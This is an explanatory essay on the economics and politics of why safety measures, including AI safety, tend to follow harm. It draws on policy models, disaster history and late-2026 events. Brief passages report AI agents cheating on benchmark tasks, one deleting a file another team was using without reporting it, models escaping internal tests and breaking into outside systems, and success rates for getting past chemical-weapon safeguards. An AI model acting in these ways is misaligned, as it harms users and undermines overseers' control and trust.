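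From the outside, this looks just like myopia, because managers who count only two years of benefit refuse the safeguard whether they have forgotten the later years or expect to be gone by then. A chart of the risk over 25 years may persuade those who have forgotten, but those who plan to leave need a reason to care, such as a bonus the company can take back if an accident happens later. An insurer that charged more for poor safety would influence both groups.

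### Safety that buyers cannot see

Customers will pay extra for a safer product only if they can tell which product is safer. Suppose a safe AI agent is worth $10 a month more to a buyer than an unsafe one and costs its maker $7 a month more to provide. If half the agents on sale are safe and buyers can't tell which, they will pay about $5 extra for any of them. A maker that drops the safety features saves $7 and can charge the same price. Once enough makers have done this, buyers stop paying anything extra. Low demand in such a market is a poor measure of how much buyers value safety.

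Trout thinks ordinary users can judge the everyday reliability of chatbots fairly well from reviews and public tests. Businesses find this harder. They may use an AI system throughout their operations, but they can't see what data it learned from, and it changes quickly.

On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing the kind of figures they lack. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how AI models perform on 17 safety benchmarks. One benchmark tests 20 models for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. It uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

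OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Knowing who developed a model does not reliably predict its rate, since two other Google models, released within a week of each other in November, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs.

The results depend on what counts as cheating and how well the testers detect it. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. AISI uses another AI model to detect cheating and treats the totals as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them, but this also makes the scores harder for outsiders to check.

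It is too early to know whether buyers respond to these figures. A good test would compare models of similar ability and price before and after the figures were published, to see whether customers moved to the ones that cheat less. Customers have a selfish reason to switch, since an agent that fakes its work harms the business that uses it. They may also take minor cheating as a warning, as *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) suggests.

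Companies choosing a model have much less reason to respond to some of Gray Swan's other scores. Gray Swan also estimates how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. The rate was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Publishing these rates lets a company that wants an agent to write software see which model has the stronger safeguards. But the company gains almost nothing from the lower rate, because the victims of a chemical attack would probably be strangers who had no say in which model it chose.

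### What prevention is worth to everyone

For an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction, the people who would bear the harm are the whole population. Jones, an economist at Stanford, estimated how much they should be willing to spend to reduce the risk from AI. In his model a typical person divides their income between consumption now and reducing a single future risk of extinction. The best amount to spend satisfies this equation:

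spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is about 180 times yearly consumption, because the average American consumes about $56,000 a year and policymakers value a life at about $10 million. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the equation gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

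The effectiveness of spending changes as spending rises, so Jones then solved a fuller version. His main case assumes a 1% chance of extinction, realized after ten years, and that people place no value on future generations. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year. Over ten years, this adds up to 1.58 years of GDP and reduces the chance of extinction from 1% to about 0.67%.

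| Change to the main case | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn from wide ranges, such as a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations. But in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. The case for a large budget therefore depends on whether people know how to reduce the risk by spending money, and the effectiveness figures are assumptions rather than measurements.

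Estimates of actual spending on AI safety are poor. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post written with AI help, put 1% of US GDP at about $290 billion. The title means that spending would have to rise more than a thousandfold (an OOM is an order of magnitude). If the comparison is with the 1% figure, that implies current spending of less than $290 million a year. The true total depends on what counts as safety, since much safety work also improves the product, but even ten times $290 million would be only about 0.01% of US GDP.

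Society spends much less than Jones recommends, and externalities could account for much of the shortfall among developers. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of extinction is worth $100,000 to each American, or about $34 trillion in total. A developer worth $1 trillion that would lose everything has an expected loss of $10 billion from the same risk, about 0.03% of the $34 trillion. Its executives would also lose their lives, but a selfish executive would count only their own.

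This explanation fits governments less well, since they act for the people who would be harmed. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even without special concern for the distant future. Part of the benefit would go to other countries, which gives each government some reason to leave the spending to others. But Jones's calculation counts only what people would pay to protect their own lives, so benefits to foreigners cannot explain why the US government spends so little on its own citizens' behalf.

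### Why demand would rise after a harm

If incentives were the whole explanation, an accident could raise demand only by changing who pays. Accidents often do change this. Victims sue, and a successful case shows others how to sue. Customers leave or insist on contracts that make the company responsible, and legislatures add fines. Even the prospect of a verdict or a new law is enough to raise what a company expects to pay. In the worked example, suppose lawsuits against other companies lead the managers to expect to bear 60% of a loss instead of 30%. The safeguard is now worth about $41,600 to the business, so the business buys it, even though it still estimates the chance of a loss at 1%.

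The nuclear industry partly fits this account. After Three Mile Island, operators saw how much another company's accident could cost them, and they began to police each other. But in 1975, as Trout notes, Congress had already made them share the cost of one another's worst accidents, and they created no effective body to police themselves until after the meltdown. He attributes the delay to the law collecting the money only after an accident. That can't be the whole reason, because operators who took the risk seriously would have wanted to avoid a large bill even if it came late. The accident probably changed their beliefs about the risk as well as their costs.

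Homeowners buy flood insurance after a flood and cancel it a few years later. A change in who pays for the damage cannot easily explain this, because that has not changed when they cancel. Some company managers also build up cash after a hurricane strikes nearby, even though their own exposure is the same as before.

The two explanations can work together. A business that bears 30% of the loss will buy the safeguard if it believes the yearly chance of an accident is above about 1.9%, compared with 0.58% for a business that bears all of it. The first business refuses when it estimates the chance correctly, but buys when, after a frightening story, it believes the chance is 10%. Once the fear passes, it has no reason to renew. If a court ruling instead made it responsible for the whole loss, it would keep buying for as long as the ruling stood, even after everyone had forgotten the accident.

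## Third explanation: waiting for evidence can be sensible

A business that would bear the whole loss, and estimates the risk as well as anyone can, may still be right to delay buying a safeguard. If it will soon know much more about the risk, waiting may save it money. In 2003 Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn used this idea to explain why sensible managers might put off some spending on computer security until after a breach.

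*Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and colleagues, 2015) restates the example. A company can hire security consultants for the rest of the year for a fixed, nonrefundable fee of $1 million. The consultants will prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal odds, and after a month the company will know which. If it hires them at once, it saves $1.44 million on average, a net gain of $440,000. If it waits a month, it hires them only if the monthly saving is $200,000. It would then gain $1.2 million after the fee over the remaining 11 months, and because the chance of this is 50%, waiting is worth $600,000 on average. Economists call the freedom to postpone such a decision a real option, and here it is worth the difference of $160,000.

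### Waiting in the worked example

The managers in the worked example faced a 1% yearly chance of disaster. Suppose instead that the chance is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%, which still averages 1%, and that they will learn which it is after one year. The business will use its AI agent for five years, so a safeguard bought after a year of waiting would protect it for only four.

If the managers wait and learn that the chance is 1.8%, the safeguard will save $28,800 a year from the second year to the fifth. Those savings are worth about $97,300 today, and the $40,000 price, paid a year from now, is worth about $38,100 today, so they gain about $59,200 by buying. If they learn that the chance is 0.2%, the remaining savings are worth only about $10,800 today, so they don't buy and gain nothing. The first outcome has a 50% chance, so waiting is worth about $29,600.

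| Size of the loss | Value of buying now | Value of waiting a year, then buying only if the chance is 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $29,300 | $29,600 |
| $3 million | $63,900 | $53,900 |

Waiting is better by only $300 when the loss is $2 million, and worse by $10,000 when it is $3 million. On average, waiting cuts the cost of the safeguard by about $21,000, because half the time the business never buys it and the other half it pays a year later. This saving is the same whatever the size of the loss, but the value of the protection the business gives up rises from about $20,600 for a $2 million loss to about $31,000 for a $3 million loss. Buying now is better for any loss above about $2.03 million.

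The managers could not learn the true chance from their own experience, because a year without an accident would lower the probability that they face the higher risk only from 50% to 49.6%. They would need evidence from other businesses. If 1,000 similar businesses without the safeguard reported their accidents for a year, the total would be about 2 at a 0.2% chance and about 18 at a 1.8% chance.

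Sharing information can also make it sensible to act sooner. Gordon and colleagues supposed that their company joined an industry group and could then predict its monthly savings with 85% accuracy. Its best plan was to hire the consultants immediately if the prediction was favorable and wait otherwise. This plan was worth $646,000, compared with $600,000 for simply waiting. Acting on the prediction was worthwhile as long as it was more than about 72% accurate.

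A business that is really waiting for evidence should be willing to pay for it. In the worked example with a $2 million loss, learning the true chance today instead of in a year is worth about $12,800. Managers who don't try to find out, for example by sharing reports, commissioning a test or running a trial, are probably delaying the purchase for some other reason. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models when businesses should adopt AI, favors limited trials if what the company learns will still be useful after it replaces the model. A business unsure of its agent could start by letting it work on a copy of the database.

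The retailer Target is a less clear case. After discovering a major data breach in December 2013, it told investors that it would speed up a planned investment of about $100 million in chip cards and card readers. Gordon and colleagues present this as a striking example of a company that reacts to breaches instead of preparing for them. Target had already decided to buy the technology, so it can't have learned from the breach that chip cards were worth having, but it may have learned that delay was more expensive than it had thought.

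### Three models of learning about AI harms

When society is unsure how dangerous AI is, it can delay either safety protections or AI itself. Three economic models of delaying AI lead to different conclusions, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about where evidence comes from.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that evidence comes with time, however little anyone uses AI. In their model, each industry can switch to AI, which may or may not turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some industries that have switched will be unable to switch back. An industry should adopt AI when

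yearly gain from AI > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck with AI after a disaster

Here μ is the current probability that AI will turn out to be disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would occur in that case, and η is the probability that the industry could not switch back. In their illustration, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%, so their product starts at 0.5% a year. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. The industries where AI could do the least harm should therefore adopt it first, and the others should follow as confidence grows.

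In this illustration, AI should take about 40 years to reach every industry if it adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. A more powerful technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage grows with its abilities, and a short delay gives up only a small part of its long-run benefits. It should instead spread faster if the damage would be smaller than what AI produces.

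Acemoglu and Lensman assume that AI starts out no more productive than the technology it replaces, and that a disaster would cost each industry one to five times its output. Under their formula, if AI adds 0.6 points to growth, no industry should use it for about the first 18 years. They acknowledge that the true values are hugely uncertain, so these periods are not forecasts.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that the more people use AI, the more likely they are to discover its harms. For example, a new social media algorithm might look harmless at first and change how people behave only once it is widely used.

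Suppose AI brings benefits of $10 billion a year and has a 35% chance of also doing $30 billion of damage a year. Its first year in full use loses $0.5 billion on average. But if everyone uses it, any damage comes to light within that year and society can stop. There is a 65% chance that AI is harmless and brings $10 billion in the second year, which adds $6.5 billion on average. Under Gans's assumptions, the average value of AI over the two years, without discounting, depends on how widely people use it at first and whether society can stop:

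| Use in the first year | If society can stop | If society cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| Half | $2.75 billion | $1 billion |
| Full | $6 billion | −$1 billion |

Society should use AI widely at once if it can stop using it later, even though it expects to lose money in the first year. If stopping won't be possible, limited use is better because some evidence arrives before everyone is committed. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) therefore recommends small experiments instead of a pause.

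Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also assume that evidence comes from use, but they let a regulator choose the number of users. The regulator either allows a full release or requires a test on a limited group, and later approves the product or withdraws it. The chance that the test reveals anything is

(users in the test ÷ users needed to be certain)^a

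where a is between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5, a test with 1% of the users needed for certainty has a 10% chance of being informative. If a is 0.1, the same test has a 63% chance. The case for testing before release therefore depends heavily on how much a small test can reveal.

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers care too little about harm to others and are also too optimistic about it. Charging developers for the damage they cause is then insufficient, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little. The regulator can't correct for this with a higher charge, since it doesn't know what each developer believes. Limiting the number of users avoids this problem. They cite Project Glasswing as an example of a limited release, in which Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the model's risks. The project is evidence that a developer will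 sometimes limit a release voluntarily, but not that it will choose the same limit as a regulator.

| Assumption | Acemoglu and Lensman | Gans | Guerreiro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where evidence comes from | The passage of time | Real use | A limited test or a full release |
| Can society stop using AI? | Not in every industry | Considers both cases | Yes, in the main model |
| Do companies ignore harm to others? | Partly | Not considered | Partly, and they are too optimistic |
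| Best policy | Adopt slowly, starting where AI could do least harm | Adopt early if society can stop | Test, then approve or withdraw |

Whether evidence of a harm can be gathered before release probably depends on the harm. A developer can test how well a model carries out cyberattacks before anyone outside the company uses it, but it can't find out through testing how ten years of chatbot use will affect children's education. Acemoglu and Lensman's advice therefore suits cyberattacks better, while Gans's suits chatbots in education.

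None of the models supports waiting passively. Slow adoption and limited tests are themselves protections. Gans comes closest to arguing for letting harm happen first, but in his model early use is worthwhile only if someone notices the harm and acts on it. A government that allows wide use without collecting incident reports accepts the harm and learns much less from it.

### Rules made in fear and rules made too early

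Even when a harm provides evidence, people may respond to it badly. In 1999 Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran described how public alarm can reinforce itself, a process they called an availability cascade. Through the availability heuristic, news of a danger leads more people to think it likely. They then talk about it, which leads to more news. People with doubts may keep quiet to avoid seeming indifferent to the victims.

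One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples was Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State built around a chemical dump. Alarm about it in the late 1970s helped persuade Congress to pass an expensive national clean-up law, although they argued that the evidence of harm to residents did not justify so much alarm. Probability neglect adds to the danger of legislating in response to alarm, since frightened people may demand protection against the most vivid harm instead of the most likely one. Their argument is a reason for legislators to let alarm subside before they act, and equally a reason to design rules before an accident frightens people.

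Rules written before an accident can overlook technology that soon becomes important. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, point out that the European Union's 2021 proposal for an AI law was more than 100 pages long but never used the words "large language model" or "generative". ChatGPT appeared the next year. The EU added rules for general-purpose models before it adopted the law in 2024, so legislators can fix an early rule if they are willing to reopen it.

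Bryan and Teodoridis are more worried about rules that stop people from trying alternatives. In the 1950s, researchers were studying dozens of types of nuclear reactor. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and its safety rules favored the same designs. Light water reactors came to dominate the industry worldwide, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising design for safety or efficiency. Gans cites earlier work by Bryan that traces the choice of reactor to military priorities, so regulation may not be the only cause.

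An early rule can also make a company less safe. The 2015 report by Gordon and colleagues proves that if a company has a fixed security budget and already divides it in the best way, forcing it to spend more on one measure makes a breach more likely, because it has to spend less on the others. If the company was dividing its budget badly, the same rule might help. A regulator that doesn't yet know which safeguards work can't tell whether its rule will make a breach more or less likely.

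Bryan and Teodoridis would restrict AI developers before harm occurs only if the harm is specific, foreseeable and preventable, and they would keep the rules easy to change. The deletion of a customer's live data by an AI agent probably meets those conditions by now, but harm from abilities that no model yet has may not, however serious it would be.

### When it is safe to wait

Waiting for evidence is sensible only if people can survive and reverse the first harm, the harm reveals the larger risk, and people can add protection quickly afterwards.

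Ordinary AI failures often meet the condition that the harm can be reversed, as when PocketOS and Grigorev recovered their data. Others do not, because nobody can make leaked medical records secret again, and bad advice from a chatbot can contribute to a death.

A catastrophe does not meet this condition. If the loss in the worked example were $200 million instead of $2 million, waiting would still save only about $21,000 on the safeguard but give up protection worth about $2.1 million. Waiting can make sense for a very large loss if the protection is also very expensive, as a long halt to AI development would be. But after human extinction, nobody would be left to use what was learned. When a release cannot be reversed, Guerreiro and colleagues' two-stage policy becomes a single decision to allow the product if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms and forbid it otherwise.

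Ordinary failures also tend to be informative. They are common enough to count, and when an agent deletes one company's database, that is good evidence of the danger to other companies using similar agents. But the evidence goes out of date as developers replace their models, so last year's accident rate may be too high or too low for this year's agent.

The absence of a catastrophe provides much less evidence, because there is only one world to observe. Suppose the yearly chance of a global AI catastrophe is either 0.2% or 1.8%, and both are equally likely. Ten years without a catastrophe would lower the probability that the higher figure is correct only from 50% to 46%. Better evidence would have to come from tests or from smaller accidents with the same cause, and such an accident may not happen before a catastrophe does. An AI system deleting a database, for example, is little evidence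 of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Even among ordinary failures, some protections take much longer to add than others. Railway could act quickly after the PocketOS incident because it only had to extend an existing undo period to programs. Target had a plan, the money and a proven technology, but it expected to finish introducing chip cards only by the first quarter of 2015, more than a year after it discovered the breach.

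A rush of buyers can add to the delay. Suppose so many businesses order the safeguard in the worked example after bad news about AI agents that it arrives a year late. For a $2 million loss, the value of waiting falls from $29,600 to about $16,500, below the $29,300 value of buying at the start.

For catastrophic risks, the speed of the response depends partly on how the developer releases the model. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it, but it can't recall copies of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) once people have downloaded them. Society may also be slow to respond. In an earlier version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) noted that electricity spread slowly enough for people to develop wiring codes and license electricians, whereas AI is spreading faster than regulation. Gans, whose model offers the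 most support for early use, warns that by the time a harm appears, the prevailing kind of AI may be too far ahead for anyone to switch to a safer one. He suggests paying for research on several alternatives in the meantime.

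## Fourth explanation: governments act after visible disasters

Governments may not provide protection even when most people want it. In a Gallup poll, 80% of US adults wanted AI safety rules even if they slowed development, but Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI models by early December 2026. According to the fourth explanation, the delay is political, and governments usually pass safety laws only after a disaster makes them urgent. Another possibility is that politicians ignore the 80% because few of those people will change their vote over the issue.

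### Why a disaster can pass a law

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why a legislature can ignore a problem for years and then deal with it in months. A law needs a problem that officials take seriously, a workable proposal and a favorable political mood, and these usually develop separately. Researchers, civil servants and campaigners work on proposals whether or not anyone in power is interested. Now and then a crisis or an election brings the three together and creates what Kingdon called a policy window, a short time in which a law can pass. The window closes when attention moves elsewhere or officials feel they have done enough. That leaves little time to write a law from scratch, so the proposal that passes is often one that somebody drafted years before.

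Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied the crises themselves in *After Disaster* (1997). He called them focusing events, which he defined as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of worse harm, affect a particular place or group most, and become known to the public and policymakers at the same time. Birkland compared how Congress reacted to several kinds of disaster. After earthquakes, members discussed how to prevent damage, because scientists and engineers had been pressing them to do so for years. No comparable group of experts campaigned about hurricanes, and members talked mostly about relief after them.

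The US drug law of 1938 is an example. The previous law, passed in 1906, let companies sell new medicines without testing whether they were poisonous. Senator Royal Copeland introduced a stronger bill in 1933, but manufacturers and advertisers opposed it, and it made little progress for four years. In the autumn of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug dissolved in toxic diethylene glycol. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because of its name, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. President Roosevelt signed the new law in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths.

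The deaths also changed the bill. Earlier drafts had not required a company to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, but the final law, passed in 1938, did. Congress did not require evidence that drugs work until 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had proposed that rule in 1961, before most Americans had heard of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. Thalidomide's danger had nothing to do with whether it worked as a sedative, but the alarm over it helped Kefauver's bill pass.

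Cases like these are easy to collect, because people remember the disasters that led to laws and forget the ones that didn't. They also don't show whether the public wanted the protection beforehand.

### What voters reward

Politicians would have a reason to act before a disaster if voters rewarded governments for preventing one. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters do, using county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 and records of disaster damage and federal spending. The spending included relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. They measured whether a county gave the president's party more votes after receiving more of either kind in the previous three years. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for the national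 result, the damage the county had suffered and its previous vote.

Doubling relief spending raised the vote share of the president's party by about half a percentage point on average, while preparedness spending had no detectable effect. When the researchers left out each election in turn, four of the five estimates for preparedness spending were slightly negative, and none was statistically different from zero.

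Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, more than $7 of it within a single election cycle. Even voters who cared only about the next few years had reason to support this spending, so impatience alone cannot explain their indifference to it. They may not have noticed the benefit, because people don't see the flood damage that a levee prevents. They may also prefer to receive money themselves. Most relief spending went to direct payments, while preparedness spending mostly funded projects with shared benefits.

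Federal spending followed the votes:

| Three years before the election of | Relief per person | Preparedness per person | Preparedness per dollar of relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | $0.28 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | $0.03 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | $0.01 |

These figures leave out grants to fire departments, which grew dramatically after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and were mostly for terrorism preparedness. With these grants included, preparedness spending before the 2004 election was $3.55 per person. The attacks led the government to prepare for the kind of disaster that had just happened, but spending to prepare for floods, hurricanes and earthquakes fell before Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005.

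Disaster relief may win fewer votes than it appears to. Healy and Malhotra cite earlier research that attributed nearly half of federal disaster relief to political considerations. If a president sends more relief to places the party is already courting, campaign visits and advertising may account for some of the votes. This problem affects the finding about preparedness less, unless presidents direct preparedness spending to places where they are losing support.

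Better information may also make voters less indifferent to preparedness. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study in which researchers traced opposition to preparedness spending to missing or mistaken information about its advantages over relief, not to a lack of personal experience of disasters. This casts doubt on the idea that disasters change policy by changing the minds of the people they hit. Disasters may do more to change the priorities of politicians and journalists.

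### The pandemic funding cycle

Governments have repeatedly taken up pandemic preparedness after a scare and then neglected it. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress gave state and local health departments about $940 million a year to prepare for emergencies. By 2020 they were getting about $675 million a year. Covid then killed more than a million Americans, and by 2024 the program had about $735 million, less than half its original budget after adjusting for inflation. The White House's budget proposal for 2026 would have ended the program.

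Congress spent trillions of dollars responding to Covid. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic, but Congress never funded the plan at close to that scale. Some of the emergency money paid for laboratories and vaccine research that will help next time, so the preparedness budget understates what the country gained. Even so, Congress spent far more on relief than on preparedness, much as Healy and Malhotra found for floods and storms.

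Even Covid did not lead governments to adopt some of the protections that experts had already proposed. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, point out that biosecurity experts had worried for years about accidents in laboratories that make viruses more dangerous. Covid drew worldwide attention to pandemics, and scientists could not rule out a laboratory accident as its cause. Governments still did not agree to ban the riskiest experiments, and the question became more partisan. In Kingdon's terms, there was a serious problem and a proposal, but the politics were unfavorable.

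### How highly voters rank AI

Polls about AI are consistent with both the political explanation and the less flattering one. In a survey published in June 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. People can agree with that statement without giving anything up, so their answers are a better guide when they have to weigh AI against other issues they vote on.

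In the congressional elections of November 2026, 56% of voters told pollsters that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their choice. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that larger shares named corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. Respondents could evidently name several factors, so 56% is not the share who put AI first. The question also combined AI with data centers, so it counted together voters worried about electricity bills and voters worried about losing control of a superhuman machine. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI did not decide people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures.

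Those ballot measures are the best evidence that the public wanted more protection than politicians had provided. Voters approved bans or restrictions on data centers in at least 38 jurisdictions, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). They did so without a disaster, when asked directly. But people who live near a data center can see it and may blame it for their bills. Voters can't use a local ballot to decide whether a company in San Francisco should test its next model for longer, and far fewer people would know how to answer that question.

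### The dispute over warning shots

Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* reports that one AI chief executive told the computer scientist Stuart Russell he did not expect governments to step in before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive considered this the best case, because the alternative was that they would never step in. An executive has some interest in believing this, since it makes restraint by his own company look pointless.

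A warning shot is an AI harm short of catastrophe that changes how seriously people take larger risks. Mario Herger, a technology researcher, wrote in 2021 that AI safety would become a priority only after an "AI Pearl Harbor" that killed thousands of people or led to the theft of hundreds of billions of euros. *It's going to take a catastrophic event* (Cuthbertson, 2025) contrasts this prediction with the hope of Sean McGregor, who started a public database of AI incidents. McGregor thinks a record of smaller harms could change policy without such a catastrophe, much as oil spills and acid rain led to environmental protection.

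Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, warn against counting on either. They expect the signs to worsen gradually, so each one will seem familiar by the time it arrives. They think an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster that people survive would come from a weaker system. The survivors might then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, developers could argue that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

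The weakest point in this argument is the assumption that a dangerous AI would succeed at its first serious attempt. An AI capable of great damage might still misjudge its chances, as people often do. Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger argument about people learning the wrong lessons from a disaster. They also concede that a prepared group can use a shock for largely unrelated purposes. After the attacks of September 11, officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq were able to go to war there, although the attackers were based mainly in Afghanistan. A modest AI disaster could likewise lead to a ban on superhuman AI if people in government already had a plan for one.

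Other campaigners think leaders will act without a disaster once they understand that AI threatens their own lives. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had detonated one. But governments that foresaw the power of the bomb hurried to build it. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament but could not agree on how to achieve it. They signed a treaty restricting nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had nearly led to war.

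Protecting the ozone layer is a better precedent. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons, four years after chemists warned that these gases could destroy ozone and seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. However, manufacturers had cheap substitutes for the gases, and AI developers have none for their most capable models.

If regulation does depend on warning shots, safety work could make it less likely. Developers have commercial reasons to prevent embarrassing accidents, and fewer accidents mean less public concern and less pressure for laws. But the work that prevents these accidents may leave the largest risks unchanged. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2%, and a moderate accident would have a 30% chance of leading to a law that halves it. The accident would then lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage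 points on average. Safety work that prevents the accident would reduce the overall risk only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.3 points in other ways.

That calculation ignores the accident's victims, and it depends on how likely the accident is to lead to such a law, which nobody knows. If the chance were only 5%, the safety work would need to lower the chance of catastrophe by just 0.05 percentage points. The experience of Covid suggests that the chance of such a law is low. Developers can also raise the alarm without hurting anyone, by publishing what goes wrong in their tests.

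### The test of late 2026

The second half of 2026 tested these arguments, because concern about AI rose sharply without a catastrophe. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had escaped from internal tests and broken into other organizations' systems. The damage was limited, but the disclosures fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event because they showed that greater harm was possible. A US advocacy group called one of the attacks a "warning shot". The Center for AI Safety reported that by early August, bipartisan pairs of House members had introduced two bills. One would let the government suspend models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, and the other would require developers to be able to shut their systems down.

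In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention surged, and chief executives of leading AI companies called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). Coxon's post on X passed 100 million views within days. A very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had reached 6.1 million, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had reached about a million in its first 48 hours. Fortune (2026) compared the three posts and attributed the difference more to reach and political timing than to the argument. Kingdon would have expected this, although luck also affects which posts spread.

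One House Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, that Congress should "act with urgency". *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reported that President Trump resisted a slowdown. Some experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). In October, six AI companies signed an accord with the White House (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter*), an agreement that is easier to reach and to abandon than a law.

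On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement that humans must keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check their work. The government's own AI Security Institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

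Burnham also cited a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry a week earlier, which he believed AI tools had made possible. The attack cannot have prompted the plan, which Stanciuc (2026) had already reported in September in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. It more directly affected a cybersecurity bill that the government already intended to pass. Ministers promised to amend the bill to require a review of whether it should cover government services. This is a small example of what Kingdon described, in which a recent shock changes a bill that was ready.

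The Compact is not yet binding on anyone. Britain will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This may postpone binding rules for British developers. The Compact faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable, the Greek news site Enikos reported in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026).

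The clearest binding action on a frontier model came before any of this. In June, the US government ordered restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The government had lifted them by early July. Governments can therefore act quickly without a disaster when an official can give an order. The fourth explanation applies mainly to laws, which need a majority and which opponents have many chances to block.

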